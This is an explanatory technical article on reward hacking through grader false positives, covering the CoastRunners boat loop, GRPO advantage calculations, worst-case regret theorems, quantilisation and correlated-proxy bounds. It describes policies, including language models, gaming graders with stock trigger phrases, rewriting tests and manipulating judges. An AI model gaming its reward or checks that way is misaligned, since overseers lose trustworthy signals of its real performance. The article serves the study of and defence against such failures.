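# Reward hacking through false positives: how policies exploit bad behaviour that a reward function scores as good

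## What a false positive in a reward function is and why training finds it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and scoring. The program attempts a task, a reward function scores the attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the program to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more common. Engineers use it to train programs that play games and control robots, and to improve how large language models reason, write code and answer requests. The policy is the rule or model that chooses the behaviour, and training changes it. In a racing game, the policy turns what is on the screen into steering. A language model is itself the policy, and one piece of its behaviour is usually one whole answer.

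Each behaviour has a true reward, which is the score the designers would give if they judged it correctly, and a proxy reward, which is the score the policy receives in training. The grader computes the proxy reward, and may be a formula, a set of software tests, a classifier, another language model, or a person. Designers train on a proxy because nobody can judge millions of attempts carefully. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call the difference between the two scores the proxy gap.

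In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used several graders to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. A program compared the model's final answers to mathematics problems with known solutions, and a compiler ran its code against prepared test cases. For general requests, they trained separate models to predict which answers people would prefer. They did not use learned graders for reasoning tasks because they had seen policies learn to exploit them during large-scale training.

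A false positive is behaviour with low true reward that the grader scores as good. Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward through such behaviour. A false positive that is very rare in a policy's first attempts can become the policy's main behaviour by the end of training, though many false positives never become more common. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies of graders for language models and conclude that the harm from grader errors depends less on how often they occur than on whether the policy can find and reproduce them.

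### The boat race

A well-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who trained a policy to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Human players take the aim to be finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. However, players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not directly by progressing around the course. Clark and Amodei assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing, and they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing.

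The policy found an isolated lagoon where it steered in a wide circle and knocked over three targets, timing each lap so that the targets had just reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track. The policy scored on average 20% higher than human players.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, use the case to introduce their formal model of corrupt rewards. They note that the boat lost every race, so its true reward was very low while its proxy reward stayed high. In their illustration, the two rewards agree on most routes and separate only in the loop. The proxy reward was therefore a reasonable guide to most of what a boat could do, but the policy ended up in the loop, where it was not. The training algorithm had not malfunctioned. Google DeepMind (2020) classes the points for targets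 as a shaping reward, a small reward given along the way to make a task easier to learn, and observes that these points changed the best available policy from racing to circling.

### Four outcomes of grading

Many graders return only a pass or a fail. Comparing that verdict with the true reward gives four possible outcomes.

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Truly good behaviour** | True positive | False negative |
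| **Truly bad behaviour** | False positive | True negative |

Graders that return a number, such as the score in CoastRunners, fit the same table once someone chooses a threshold for a good score.

Four measures follow from the table. The false-positive rate is the share of truly bad behaviour that the grader accepts. The false-negative rate is the share of truly good behaviour that it rejects. Precision is the share of accepted behaviour that is truly good. Youden's J is the grader's acceptance rate for good behaviour minus its acceptance rate for bad behaviour. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a grader that ignores quality.

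Suppose a policy makes 1,000 attempts at a task, of which 200 are correct. The grader accepts 95% of the correct attempts and 1% of the wrong ones. That is 190 correct attempts and 8 wrong ones, a precision of 96%, which most engineers would be content with. Now suppose the 8 wrong attempts share a feature, such as a stock opening phrase, and the grader accepts anything containing it. Such a feature is called a trigger. If the policy learns to use the phrase every time, the grader will accept all 1,000 attempts, even if none are correct.

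| | Before training | After training, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and accepted | 190 | 0 |
| Correct and rejected | 10 | 0 |
| Wrong and accepted | 8 | 1,000 |
| Wrong and rejected | 792 | 0 |
| Share accepted | 19.8% | 100% |
| Precision | 96% | 0% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 100% |

The grader is the same in both columns, but the policy has changed, and so have the attempts being graded. An error rate therefore depends on both the grader and the policy, and a figure such as "1% false positives" is clear only if we know which policy produced the outputs. The rate can change quickly during training. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues trained small language models on arithmetic with a grader that also accepted wrong answers close to the right one. The false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50 of a 500-step run.

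### The training loop

In each training step, the current policy produces a batch of attempts, the grader scores them, and the algorithm changes the policy's parameters to make better-scoring attempts more likely and the others less likely. The changed policy then produces the next batch.

A widely used algorithm for language models is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It draws a group of answers to the same question and gives each one an advantage:

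advantage = (score of this answer − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

A positive advantage makes an answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The advantage depends entirely on how an answer compares with the other answers to the same question (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). Guo and colleagues used groups of 16 answers. If the grader accepts 8 of the 16, each accepted answer has an advantage of +1 and each rejected answer has −1. If it accepts only one, that answer has an advantage of about +3.9 and the other fifteen have about −0.26 each.

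Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derives the general formula for pass-or-fail grading. When the grader accepts a share p of the policy's answers to a question, an accepted answer has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and a rejected one −√(p/(1 − p)). The algorithm therefore reinforces an accepted answer more strongly when acceptance is rarer. This helps a policy learn from an occasional success on a hard question. But if the policy cannot yet solve the question and the only accepted answer in the group is a false positive, that wrong answer gets the largest advantage possible for that group size.

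If the 1,000 attempts above are answers to a single question, p is 0.198. The 190 correct accepted answers and the 8 false positives each have an advantage of about +2.0, because the algorithm receives only the verdict, not the reason for it. In the usual form of GRPO, the advantage applies equally to every part of an answer, so the stock phrase is reinforced as much as any step of the reasoning.

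Mroueh also proves that, for any pass-or-fail reward, repeated updates in an idealised version of GRPO settle at a higher probability of acceptance than the policy started with. Gupta and Joshi conclude from this that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including false positives.

In Mroueh's idealised update, the probability of every accepted answer to a question grows by the same factor, so the ratio of 190 correct answers to 8 false positives stays fixed. Amplification alone therefore does not take the policy from 8 false positives to 1,000. If training pushed acceptance on this question close to 100%, about 96% of the answers would be correct and 4% would be false positives. The false-positive rate would still approach 100%, because hardly any wrong answers would remain for the grader to reject. The damage would be small on questions like this one, and large only on questions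 where the policy had few correct answers to begin with.

A real policy, such as a language model, uses the same parameters to answer every question, so a change that makes the stock phrase more likely on one question makes it more likely on the others, where it scores just as well. Learning to solve one sum correctly helps only partly with the next. The phrase also scores more reliably. In the example, attempts that contain it always pass, while the remaining 992 attempts pass about 19% of the time. Their average advantages are +2.0 and slightly below zero, respectively. Each update favours the phrase as long as that difference lasts.

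The difference shrinks if the policy learns the task quickly enough. A policy that always answered correctly would pass 95% of the time without the phrase and would gain little by adding it. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether the policy learns the task or the phrase first. Once the grader accepts every answer in a group, all the advantages are zero and training on that question stops, no matter how many of the answers are wrong. True reward may plateau below the level that a correct grader would have produced, or it may collapse because the behaviour that triggers the false positive displaces correct work.

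Rarity gives limited protection because training samples so many answers. The first stage of the DeepSeek work ran for 10,400 steps with 512 answers in each, or about 5.3 million answers. A trigger present in 8 answers out of 1,000 would appear about four times in every step. One present in only one answer in a million would appear about five times over the whole run, though that may be too few for the policy to learn to use it.

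To restrain changes to the policy, GRPO normally limits how much a single update can gain from changing the probability of an answer. It also penalizes the policy for drifting from a reference model. In the DeepSeek run, the penalty was small, and Guo and colleagues replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the drift but did not keep the policy close to its starting point.

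False negatives, by contrast, can become rarer during training. The 10 correct attempts that the grader rejected each have an advantage of about −0.5, the same as the 792 rejected wrong ones, so the policy produces fewer attempts like them. If the grader accepts correct work in some other form, the policy moves to that form and the false-negative rate falls. Egashira and colleagues tested an extreme version with a grader that rejected every correct answer written in English, so nearly all correct answers failed at first. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo inserted repetitive English words that caused the language-detection software to misclassify its text. Both then improved at arithmetic, though with a delay. If the grader rejects everything in some area of the task, the policy has no accepted form to move to and learns nothing there.

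### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

The 8 false positives in the example shared a feature, but they might not have. Egashira and colleagues call an error random when its probability depends only on whether the behaviour is truly good or bad, and not on anything else about the question or answer. A grader that flips 1% of its rejections to acceptances at random makes errors of this kind. A systematic error depends on some other feature of the task or behaviour, so it recurs whenever that feature does.

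If the grader's errors are random, the policy can only learn the task. In the example, a correct attempt would have a 95% chance of acceptance and a wrong one a 1% chance. No choice of wording or format could raise the 1%, so the best way to score well is still to be correct. The errors reduce J, the difference between the two acceptance rates, from 1 for a perfect grader to 0.94 here.

Only some systematic errors are exploitable. If an answer key contains a mistake on one question, the grader will accept the same wrong answer to that question every time, but the policy does not choose its questions, and the wrong answer does not help on the others. A stock phrase that the grader wrongly rewards is more useful to the policy, which can put it in any answer. An exploitable false positive is a systematic one whose trigger the policy can produce often enough for training to reinforce it. Exploitability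 therefore depends on the policy, as the error rate does. A fault in a test suite that only an expert programmer could trigger is harmless while the policy is a weak programmer, but may become exploitable later in the same training run.

Eight random acceptances and eight acceptances of one stock phrase give the same false-positive rate, precision and J. To tell them apart, someone has to read the eight attempts, guess what they have in common, and test the grader on new wrong attempts with that feature.

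### Scoring errors, omitted goals and tampering

Bad behaviour can earn a high proxy reward for several reasons, which require different fixes. In a scoring error, the grader checks for the right thing but gives the wrong score, as when a test suite is not thorough enough to catch a bug. Everitt and colleagues describe a hypothetical household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

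The boat race had a different fault. The game counted every target correctly, but the score left out the designers' goal of finishing the race, so a more accurate count would have changed nothing. Gupta and Joshi make this distinction for language models scored against a written list of criteria. They argue that a better judge reduces wrong verdicts but cannot repair a list with the wrong criteria on it. Whether an output is a false positive sometimes depends on what the designers decide they want. A correct final answer that rests on faulty reasoning is a false positive only if they care about the reasoning as well as the answer.

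A third route is tampering, where the policy interferes with the grader or the information that reaches it, for instance by rewriting the tests its code has to pass. Error rates measured before the interference then no longer apply. Gupta and Joshi list access to the grader or its inputs as one of four points where errors enter training, along with wrong reference answers, faulty answer extraction, and mistakes by the checker. Wang and colleagues arrange exploits in a similar order, from surface features such as length, through fabricated reasoning and manipulation of a judge, to changes in tests and tools. They argue that policies move along this sequence as they become more capable. This is a hypothesis, but the categories are useful even if it is wrong.

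All of these are false positives under the broad definition, because in each case behaviour with low true reward receives a high score. Better grading addresses the first kind, a better statement of the goal addresses the second, and restricted access addresses the third.

### Whether the idea explains anything

One objection to this broad definition is that it makes the claim that false positives cause reward hacking circular. If a false positive is any bad behaviour with a high score, and reward hacking is gaining score through bad behaviour, then every reward hack involves a false positive by definition. Some researchers do treat the terms as equivalent, including Reddy, Dragan and colleagues in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), whose method searches for such behaviour before anyone deploys the policy. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse,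 Howe and colleagues, 2022) seems to strengthen the objection. It proves that, over the set of all policies, including those that act at random, two reward functions can be unhackable with respect to each other only if one of them is constant, meaning that it gives the same reward to everything. If almost every proxy is hackable in principle, pointing to a false positive after the event explains little.

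Someone who watches a boat circle a lagoon and then says the reward function had a false positive has only redescribed the boat's behaviour. By definition, every reward hack involves a false positive, but a false positive need not lead to a reward hack, and which ones do is an empirical question. The concept helps explain reward hacking when someone can identify the grader's errors before training and use them to make a testable prediction about what the policy will do.

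Egashira and colleagues collected 9,216 answers from a model before training, 16 for each of 576 arithmetic questions. For a range of short phrases, they measured how often each phrase occurred and whether answers containing it tended to be better or worse than average according to a correct grader, which they call conditional advantage. They then trained the model with graders that wrongly accepted any answer containing a chosen phrase. Training tended to collapse when the phrase was common at the start and went with poor answers, and to plateau when it was common and went with good answers. Rare phrases that went with poor answers mostly faded during training and did no harm, even though the grader would have accepted any answer containing them.

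That last group is evidence against the charge of circularity, because those were false positives by any definition and the policy did not learn to exploit them. The evidence is limited because the researchers planted the errors themselves, the task was simple arithmetic, and the two measurements indicated only tendencies, with exceptions among individual phrases.

Such a forecast also requires knowing the true reward of a sample of attempts before training begins. A program can compute it for sums. For tasks such as writing, Guo and colleagues had no grader they considered reliable, so they relied on human-annotated examples and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps.

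## Proofs about the worst case

Designers who cannot check the true reward before training might want a guarantee that a grader with few errors can do only limited harm. Several groups have tried to prove such guarantees or show that none exist. Most of their results concern the worst case, meaning the least favourable arrangement of errors that the assumptions allow.

### Corrupt-reward decision processes

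Theorists usually describe a reinforcement-learning task as a Markov decision process. At each step the policy is in some state, such as a position on a race track, and chooses an action. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function gives the reward for each state. Everitt and colleagues add a corruption function, which turns a state's true reward into the reward the policy receives. They call this received reward the observed reward, which is another name for the proxy reward. All rewards lie between 0 and 1.

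When the household robot's sensor short-circuits in the shower, the corruption function returns 1, whatever the true reward is. Where the sensor works, the function returns the true reward unchanged. A state is corrupt if its true and proxy rewards differ, and a false positive is a corrupt state with a low true reward and a high proxy reward. These errors are systematic by construction, because a corrupt state gives the same wrong reward on every visit.

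Regret measures how much true reward a policy misses:

regret = (most true reward that any policy could expect to collect) − (true reward that this policy expects to collect)

Dividing total regret by the number of steps gives an average regret between 0 and 1. Worst-case regret is the largest regret across all the worlds the designers consider possible.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Everitt and colleagues prove that if the designers rule out no combination of true reward function and corruption function, every policy has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst possible policy.

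The proof pairs each world with a mirror world. A state with true reward r in the original has true reward 1 − r in the mirror world, and a different corruption function gives both worlds the same proxy rewards. A policy therefore receives the same information in both worlds and behaves the same way. If it collects true reward G over t steps in the original, it collects t − G in the mirror world.

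Let M be the most true reward that any policy could collect in the original world, and m the least. In the mirror world the most is t − m. The two regrets are:

original world: M − G

mirror world: (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m

The policy's regrets in the two worlds add up to M − m whatever it does, so the larger one is at least (M − m)/2. M − m is also the largest regret possible in the original world, because a policy that collects only m has that regret. Choosing the pair of worlds in which M − m is greatest gives the theorem. The factor is two because a policy can do no better than split the loss evenly between two worlds. If M is 90 and m is 10 over 100 steps, a policy that collects 50 has a regret of 40 in each world, and any policy that lowers its regret in one raises it in the other.

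In the robot's case, the shower reward may be false, or it may be correct and the reward for baking cakes false. The robot cannot tell which from anything it receives. Everitt and colleagues do not find this surprising, since allowing every corruption function removes any connection between proxy and true reward. The theorem is useful mainly because it shows that any guarantee requires an assumption about the errors.

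### Two corrupt states can cost nearly everything

A natural assumption is that errors are few. Everitt and colleagues let the designers designate some states as safe, such as those in which the robot is back in the laboratory, and assume that at most q of the remaining n risky states are corrupt. To make the task easier, they also assume that the policy can travel between any two states, that it can stay in any state, and that high rewards are plentiful. The last assumption means that, for any level δ, at most a share δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ, so at least half of them are worth 0.5 or more. They do not assume that the proxy reward is close to the true reward everywhere, because the boat race and the shower both violate that assumption.

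Even here, two corrupt states are enough for almost total failure. If there are 100 risky states with proxy rewards of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1.00, a policy that maximises proxy reward tries them all and stays in the one with a proxy reward of 1.00. The following world is consistent with every reward it has received.

| State | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Where the policy settles | 1.00 | 0.01 |
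| The lowest-scoring state | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| The other 98 | 0.02 to 0.99 | Same as proxy |

The policy collects 0.01 per step when 1.00 was available, so its average regret approaches 0.99. With n risky states, the average regret approaches 1 − 1/n.

The table contains one false positive and one false negative, and the false positive causes nearly all the loss. If it were the only error, the policy would still lose 0.98 per step, because the best remaining state is worth 0.99. The policy would lose nothing if the false negative were the only error, because it would stay in a state truly worth 1.00. The proof uses both errors so that high rewards remain as common as the assumption requires.

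A policy that allows for corruption can do just as badly in the worst case. Everitt and colleagues consider an ideal Bayesian policy, which starts with a probability for every possible world, updates those probabilities as rewards arrive, and maximises expected true reward. It treats the proxy reward only as evidence, so it might avoid the state with a proxy reward of 1.00 and settle in one with 0.93. However, in another world with the same proxy rewards, the 0.93 state is the false positive, with a true reward of 0.01, and the lowest-scoring state has a true reward of 1.00. Having visited every state, the policy has no further evidence to collect, so it stays where it is and its worst-case regret is again 0.99. The argument requires only that one state has strictly the highest expected true reward after the policy has visited them all, which holds for all but some highly uniform starting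 beliefs.

In this theorem, the errors are wherever the policy ends up. Even if the errors are accidental, training can lead the policy to them, because it moves the policy towards states with high proxy reward, which include false positives.

Theorists get a more favourable result when they limit the number of corrupted events instead of the number of corrupt states. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (2019) gives an algorithm whose regret over T episodes grows roughly as C√T, where C is the total number of corruptions. If C stays fixed, the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero. But a faulty sensor in the shower corrupts the reward on every visit, so C can grow as fast as T, and the bound then guarantees nothing. The result is therefore more useful for occasional interference than for a false positive that a policy can return to at will.

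### Feedback about other states

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a policy learns the reward of a state only by visiting it, so nothing it receives in other states can contradict the false reading in the shower. Everitt and colleagues therefore study decoupled feedback, in which a policy in one state can also receive information about the reward of another.

Suppose there are two states, A and B, with rewards of 0 or 1, and at most one of them is corrupt. An ordinary policy receives 0 in A and 1 in B. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, or 0 and 0 if B is corrupt, or 1 and 1 if A is corrupt. With decoupled feedback, the policy receives readings for both states while in either one. If it receives 0 for A and 1 for B in both states, those readings can be wrong only if both states are corrupt, which the assumption excludes.

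The general theorem requires that the policy can observe each state's reward either from a safe state or from more than 2q states. With two corrupt states (q = 2), five observations are enough, because at most two can be wrong and the other three must agree. When the requirement is met, the policy can learn the whole true reward function in a finite expected time, and the average regret of the Bayesian policy falls to zero. The guaranteed time is extremely long because the proof relies on a policy that moves at random. For 100 states, four actions and at most ten steps between any two states, the formula gives about 4 × 10¹⁹ steps.

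Ordinary reinforcement learning meets neither condition unless its rewards are free of corruption. A robot can meet the first if a supervisor carefully evaluates various situations for it while it is in the laboratory, and one that learns values from stories can plausibly meet the second. Everitt and colleagues regard inferring a reward function from a person's actions as a borderline case, because an action mostly carries information about states the person could reach soon.

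The theorem covers errors that depend on where the robot is when it receives the information, but not errors that depend on what the grader is judging. A supervisor who overrates confident answers will also overrate them from the laboratory, and a vote among five graders with the same bias won't correct the error. When a language-model grader wrongly accepts a stock phrase, the error depends on what is being judged, so decoupling helps only if some other grader does not share it.

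### Choosing at random among high scores

When no better feedback is available, a policy can still limit its losses by maximising less. Jessica Taylor, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, proposed a way to do this called quantilisation. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents it as an error-tolerant alternative to maximising. In the version that Everitt and colleagues analyse, the policy visits every state, picks one at random from those with a proxy reward of at least δ, and stays there.

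Let K be the number of states that reach the threshold. At most q of them are corrupt, and at worst those are worth nothing. The others are truly worth at least δ. The expected true reward per step is therefore at least δ(1 − q/K). High rewards are plentiful, so among N states K is at least (1 − δ)N. No policy can collect more than 1 per step, which gives:

average regret ≤ 1 − δ(1 − q/((1 − δ)N))

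Raising the threshold increases the value of the honest states but leaves fewer of them to dilute the corrupt ones. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(q/N), and the bound becomes:

average regret ≤ 1 − (1 − √(q/N))²

With 2 corrupt states in 100, the threshold is about 0.86 and regret is at most about 0.26, compared with 0.99 for the maximiser. The bound on regret is 0.06 if one state in a thousand is corrupt and 0.53 if one in ten is. The assumption concerns true reward. The proof instead counts high-scoring states by their proxy reward, but counting them by true reward gives the same bound.

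This protection would be unnecessary if all 100 proxy rewards in the example were correct. A policy choosing at random from those of 0.86 and above would then average 0.93 per step, 0.07 less than a policy that always chose the highest.

Other forms of randomness may not help. Everitt and colleagues describe a task in which one action leads to an honest state worth slightly less than 1, while many actions lead to a single corrupt state with a proxy reward of 1. A policy that usually maximises the proxy reward but sometimes acts at random ends up in the corrupt state almost all the time, because most of its random actions lead there too. A quantilising policy chooses at random between the two states, not between the actions, so it picks the honest one half the time.

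The bound also depends heavily on how many good states there are, as a small test on a 25-tile grid showed. One tile gave a proxy reward of 1 but a true reward of 0, while goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9 and empty tiles 0.1. With four goals, a quantilising policy with a threshold of 0.8 averaged a true reward of 0.77, while a standard learning algorithm averaged 0.01. With one goal, the same policy averaged only 0.05, and lowering the threshold to 0.2 raised this to 0.38. Results also varied widely between runs, as expected of a policy that makes one random choice and keeps to it.

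In most tasks a policy cannot collect reward by staying in one state, so Everitt and colleagues give a general version that chooses among policies that draw their reward from different states. Its bound is much weaker, and it requires an estimate of the value of every fixed policy. They call it unsuitable for practical use. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* later gave a polynomial-time algorithm for a related version.

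#### Quantilising over demonstrations

Taylor's original version chooses among actions that a trusted source, such as a human demonstrator, might have taken. It ranks them by proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction. A policy that picks from the top tenth takes any given action at most ten times as often as the demonstrator did. A false positive that appears in one in a thousand demonstrations therefore makes up at most one in a hundred of the policy's choices.

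In the earlier example of 1,000 graded attempts, picking at random from the 198 accepted ones would raise the share of false positives from 0.8% to only 4%.

*How Useful is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines when this guarantee is the best available. If the proxy may greatly overrate behaviour but can underrate it only by a limited amount, no other strategy has a better worst case. If these limits are reversed, either imitation or maximising has a better one. If the errors are unlimited in both directions, only imitation has any guarantee. Quantilization is thus suited to false positives, but it still relies on the demonstrations being mostly free of them. According to *When to use quantilization*, a penalty for unusual actions does not provide the same protection, because a policy that maximises reward minus a penalty can still settle on a single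 action, and in the worst case that action carries all the hidden loss.

Carey also tested quantilisation in three simulated tasks with flawed proxies. The maximising policies exploited the proxy in all three. In one task, a simulated leg was supposed to hop forward, but the proxy rewarded leaning, and the leg leaned forward and fell over. The quantilising policies had higher true reward than the maximisers in every task. In the hopping task, choosing from the top 1% of demonstrations also clearly beat simply imitating the demonstrations, but in the other two tasks quantilisation was somewhat worse than imitation. One of those was a pinball game, the only task to which the theoretical guarantee applied.

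Choosing the fraction is also difficult. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilisation to picking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. As the top fraction narrows, performance seems to improve while the risk rises, until the policy fails, perhaps suddenly.

### Proxies that cannot be hacked

Designers could look for a proxy that is safe to maximise instead of restraining the policy. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, a version of their 2022 paper on reward gaming, Skalse, Howe and colleagues call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If a proxy is unhackable, a change of policy that raises proxy reward cannot lower true reward.

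In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more together. Ignoring small differences in value can also make a proxy hackable. A proxy of 1 per room is safe if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5 together) above cleaning the kitchen alone.

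Once the robot can act at random, even the first proxy is unsafe. A robot that cleans the attic six days in ten and does nothing else has a proxy reward of 0.6 per day. One that cleans the attic five days in ten and the kitchen every day has a proxy reward of 0.5, although its work is worth 1.5.

A true reward function and a proxy are unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank all policies in the same order. This theorem has a short proof for policies that may use memory. If the two functions are unhackable and neither is constant, some policy is best under both and another is worst under both. A mixture of these two policies follows the best with probability λ and the worst otherwise. Any third policy has the same true reward as the mixture with λ = α and the same proxy reward as the mixture with λ = β. If α is less than β, the mixture with λ halfway between them has more true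 reward than the third policy and less proxy reward, which contradicts the assumption that the functions are unhackable. The same argument in reverse rules out α being greater than β. So α must equal β for every policy, and the two functions rank all policies in the same order.

Skalse and colleagues extend the result to policies without memory, and show that considering only policies close to the best under the proxy does not avoid it. They also prove that a useful unhackable proxy always exists if the designers restrict the policy to a finite list of options. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition to that theorem, which fails when the policies' patterns of visits to states all lie on a single line. It also proves a similar result for policies trained in a simulator, showing that over large sets of policies, practically any error in the simulator can reverse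 the order of two policies, even if the reward function is correct. For simulators, however, a finite list of policies does not guarantee that a safe approximation exists.

### Low average error and high regret

Designers usually assess a grader by its average error on a sample of behaviour. That average can be tiny even when the possible loss is total, as in the stock-phrase example, where the grader misjudged only 18 of the first 1,000 attempts.

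*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this gap. It calls a function a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the behaviour of a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. Reward hacking occurs if a policy trained on the proxy ends up with less true reward than the base policy. In the paper's traffic simulation, a few automated cars learned to raise the average speed of all vehicles, which normally goes with short journeys, by blocking the on-ramps. Traffic on the highway flowed freely while the cars behind the automated ones waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from about −2,300 for the base policy to about −57,400.

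They also prove a bound on the damage. Let r be the correlation, and measure gains over the base policy in standard deviations of each reward:

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Here χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the base policy's. It grows very quickly when rare behaviour becomes common. If training raises the frequency of a behaviour from one in a thousand to one in two, χ² is about 249. With a correlation of 0.9, the proxy reward would then have to rise by nearly seven standard deviations before the bound guaranteed any improvement. If the new policy does something that the base policy never did, the bound guarantees nothing, because the correlation contains no information about that behaviour.

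Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, go further and choose the policy that does best under the worst true reward consistent with the known correlation. Their bound on the gain is tighter than the earlier one, but both become positive at the same proxy reward. Neither bound gives a guarantee where the base policy never goes, because the worst true reward there can be arbitrarily low.

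### Heavy-tailed error

Training on a learned reward model usually includes a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. They find that whether the penalty can make up for errors in the reward depends on how common very large errors are.

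An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a level t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. Suppose the starting policy produces an error above t with probability 1/t³. For t = 1,000, that is one answer in a billion. A new policy that produces such answers 1% of the time raises its average proxy reward by about 10 or more, at a divergence of only 0.15. For t = 1,000,000, producing them once in 100,000 answers gives the same gain at a divergence of 0.0003. The policy can therefore gain any amount of proxy reward while remaining almost identical to its starting point, with almost no gain in true reward. For a light-tailed error, with probability e⁻ᵗ of exceeding t, the same gain requires a divergence of about 10 at either value of t.

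Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the penalty makes true reward grow without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true reward, and true reward itself has no upper limit.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 answers written by a language model appeared light-tailed, but for one of the reward models it was less clear whether the scores of random text were. A search for extreme cases found text that raised the score slightly but required a very large divergence. Yet other researchers had already found that training against reward models can reduce true quality. Kwa and colleagues think this happens because the errors depend on the quality of the answer. In one of their examples, the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, but only middling answers have any error. Selecting strictly for high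 scores then yields mostly middling answers, because excellent ones with equally high scores are much rarer.

A pass-or-fail grader cannot produce the heavy-tailed failure, since its reward never exceeds 1. However, its errors can still depend on the behaviour. A wrong answer that contains the right stock phrase still gets the full reward, with no extreme score to reveal the error.

### Worst cases and ordinary training

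A worst-case proof shows that a bad outcome is possible, but not how likely it is. Skalse and colleagues state that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The proxy may rank two policies in the wrong order even though training would never move from one to the other. Their definition also covers cases where the proxy underrates excellent behaviour. They consider these much less worrying, since a policy learning to wash dishes is unlikely to come across a solution to climate change. They suggest weighting each wrongly ordered pair by the chance that training encounters it. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment, the graders were hackable whichever phrase they wrongly accepted, but rare phrases that went with poor answers mostly faded.

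The reassuring theorems are just as far from practice. Everitt and colleagues' policies visit every state, which is impractical for text, since Kwa and colleagues count more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of the length they searched. The corruption function also stays fixed, so the proofs do not cover a policy that interferes with its grader during training. Even in the heavy-tailed case, the policies that gain proxy reward without drifting are one of many high-scoring families, and Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to reach others. Which policy a run reaches depends on how often the starting policy produces the trigger and how quickly it learns the task by honest means, and the worst-case bounds include neither quantity.

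## Mathematical models of training and selection

Models that follow a policy through training include starting frequencies and learning speeds. The simplest models cover one question at a time, sorting the policy's possible answers into a few groups and tracking each group's share.

### Random errors and Youden's J

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model GRPO with a pass-or-fail grader that makes random errors. Let p be the share of the policy's answers that are truly correct, TPR the grader's acceptance rate for correct answers, and FPR its acceptance rate for wrong ones. Youden's J is TPR − FPR. The grader accepts a share q of all answers, and the scores have standard deviation σ:

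q = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

σ = √(q(1 − q))

GRPO subtracts q from each score and divides by σ. The average advantages are therefore:

correct answers: (TPR − q)/σ = (1 − p) × J/σ

wrong answers: (FPR − q)/σ = −p × J/σ

The gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong answers is J/σ. In the earlier example of 1,000 attempts, J is 0.94 and σ is about 0.40. Correct answers have an average advantage of +1.89 and wrong ones −0.47, a gap of 2.36.

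Turning this gap into a prediction about training takes more assumptions. Rad and colleagues assume that each update is small and that the policy can shift probability between answers to one question without affecting any other. They also replace the random results of each group with their averages, which is called a mean-field approximation. With one kind of correct answer and one kind of wrong answer, p then changes at the rate

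η × (J/σ) × [p(1 − p)]²

where η is the learning rate. One factor of p(1 − p) arises because the algorithm can compare correct and wrong answers only if it samples both. The other arises because a given change in the odds of a correct answer moves p very little when p is already close to 0 or 1.

Every term except J is positive, so p rises towards 1 if J is above 0 and falls towards 0 if J is below 0. A negative J means that the grader accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones. At J = 0 the expected change is zero, but in practice the policy drifts because a group of 8 or 16 answers will favour one kind or the other by chance. In Rad and colleagues' own training runs on Python problems, with errors inserted at random, p also changed direction near J = 0.

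This result means that a policy still learns the task from a grader that accepts 70% of wrong answers, provided that the grader accepts every correct answer and its errors are random. Rad and colleagues summarise this as "rate, not fate", meaning that random errors change how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up.

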